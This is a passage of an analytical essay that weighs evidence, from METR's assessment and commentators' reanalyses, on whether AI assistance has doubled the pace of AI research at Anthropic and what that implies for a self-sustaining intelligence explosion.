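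The interval reflects only some of the uncertainty. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores misleading.

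Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), points out that the public models alone could fit a pattern in which scores jumped once, with Mythos, a more powerful line of Claude models, and otherwise rose at the old rate. The unreleased internal models make a single jump hard to defend, and adding the most recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

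dprkay redrew the chart under several assumptions and found a middle position. A jump at Mythos fits the data well if the slope also becomes 1.63 times as steep. Starting the new slope ten weeks after researchers first had an early version of Mythos, to give them time to make use of it, gives 1.69. dprkay's own guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. The error bars are wide enough that a single straight line remains possible. dprkay also raises the possibility that indices like AECI tend to produce straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do.

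Even if the speed-up is real, its cause is less certain than its size. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without the assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR confidently ruled out one rival explanation, faster growth in training compute. But METR thought that non-AI factors had probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes named hiring as the most important factor or one of the top two, according to dprkay. Another preferred a non-AI explanation that Anthropic removed from the public version.

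METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it described every important redaction. It adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to take the 80% figure largely on trust, and it is a guess even for the people who saw all the evidence.

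Anthropic's own account changed over the same months. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but not yet twofold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a fuller private version put the central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

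### One speed-up or two

nostalgebraist doubts that Anthropic's change of pace has much to do with AI-assisted research. The leading score on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. When nostalgebraist separated the developers, the acceleration turned out to belong to OpenAI, which led the field at the time. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in 2024. They did so in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and the change is visible in the public index without any internal data.

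OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores each seem to have doubled their rate of increase only once. If AI-assisted research had caused a second doubling, the leading scores should now be rising four times as fast as before 2024. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, which were not good enough in 2024. The simplest reading is that both companies gained from large-scale RL, Anthropic a year later than OpenAI. Anthropic's scores had been rising slightly faster than OpenAI's before either doubling, so after both doublings Anthropic was again improving faster and took the lead.

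This pattern is a good reason to doubt that AI caused the start of Anthropic's acceleration. It also fits METR's view that non-AI factors contributed in late 2025. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, months before its scores sped up, so nostalgebraist's explanation requires the company to have increased RL substantially only later in the year. That is possible, but Anthropic has published no RL spending figures that would confirm it. METR saw internal data on RL and on compute for each stage of training, and still thought AI assistance was the main cause of the current speed-up.

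Both explanations could be right, but for different periods. RL might have raised the pace in late 2025, and AI assistance might have sustained or increased it in 2026 as the easy gains from RL ran out. Future scores should help distinguish the two. If RL caused a one-time increase in the pace, Anthropic's scores should continue along the new line, or flatten as further RL becomes expensive. If AI assistance is the main cause, the line should keep getting steeper as the models improve, unless something else slows research.

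### What a doubled pace implies for the feedback loop

A doubling of the pace is a large change, but it is consistent with very different futures. METR's figures suggest that the pace doubled while AI advanced about as far as it would have in two years at the old pace. The table shows four ways this could continue, assuming that the doubling is real and that compute keeps growing as it has.

| Effect of further progress on the pace | Progress over the next two years, at the old pace |
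|---|---|
| The speed-up was temporary, and the old pace returns | 2 years' worth |
| The pace stays at double | 4 years' worth |
| Every two years' worth adds as much again to the pace | about 7 years' worth |
| Every two years' worth doubles the pace again | infinite after about 17 months |

The last two rows fit the past data equally well, since going from one to two is both an increase of one and a doubling. Only the last row reaches infinity at a finite date, and no real process could follow it that far. The second row requires no feedback loop. Two or three more years of data would distinguish these cases far better than a more precise estimate of the first doubling.

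The measured doubling also took place while Anthropic's computing power was growing, whereas a software intelligence explosion has to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose that half of the old progress came from growth in training compute and half from better methods. If the total pace doubled and the contribution of compute stayed the same, progress from methods must have tripled, from 0.5 to 1.5 in units of the old pace. If the supply of chips then stopped growing, the total would fall from 2 to at most 1.5, and to less if researchers needed larger computers to find or benefit from new methods.

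Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links and considers how much evidence METR's findings provide about each. The first link is the effect of a higher capability score on research labour, which includes the work of AI systems, adjusted for quality. Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because research labour at Anthropic grew quickly while scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress, less than he would have expected such growth to require.

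The second link is from more labour to more effective research, and he has changed his mind about it only slightly. If experiments were such a severe bottleneck that extra labour hardly helped, progress could not have doubled without faster growth in compute. That counts against the most extreme form of the objection, including the case in Whitfill and Wu's model in which labour can't replace compute at all. It does not test the milder view that a shortage of compute would cap progress at several times today's pace. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

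The third link runs from research effort back to capability. If AI progress accelerated partly because it became easier, as METR's remarks about late 2025 suggest, each unit of effort now produces more than Davidson assumed. People who accept the faster pace but deny that AI caused it have to conclude that research has become more productive for some other reason, unless the company hired faster or greatly expanded its computing power for experiments. Higher research productivity would also strengthen the loop, though a one-off gain from RL would do so only while it lasted.

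Davidson considers the findings moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion and stronger evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research. He thinks the question of self-sustaining acceleration "could still go either way". The findings suggest that the loop is stronger than Naam's estimate implied, but they don't show whether it would sustain itself on fixed hardware. The companies have not published the figures that could show this, such as how much of each year's efficiency gain would have been available without larger training runs.
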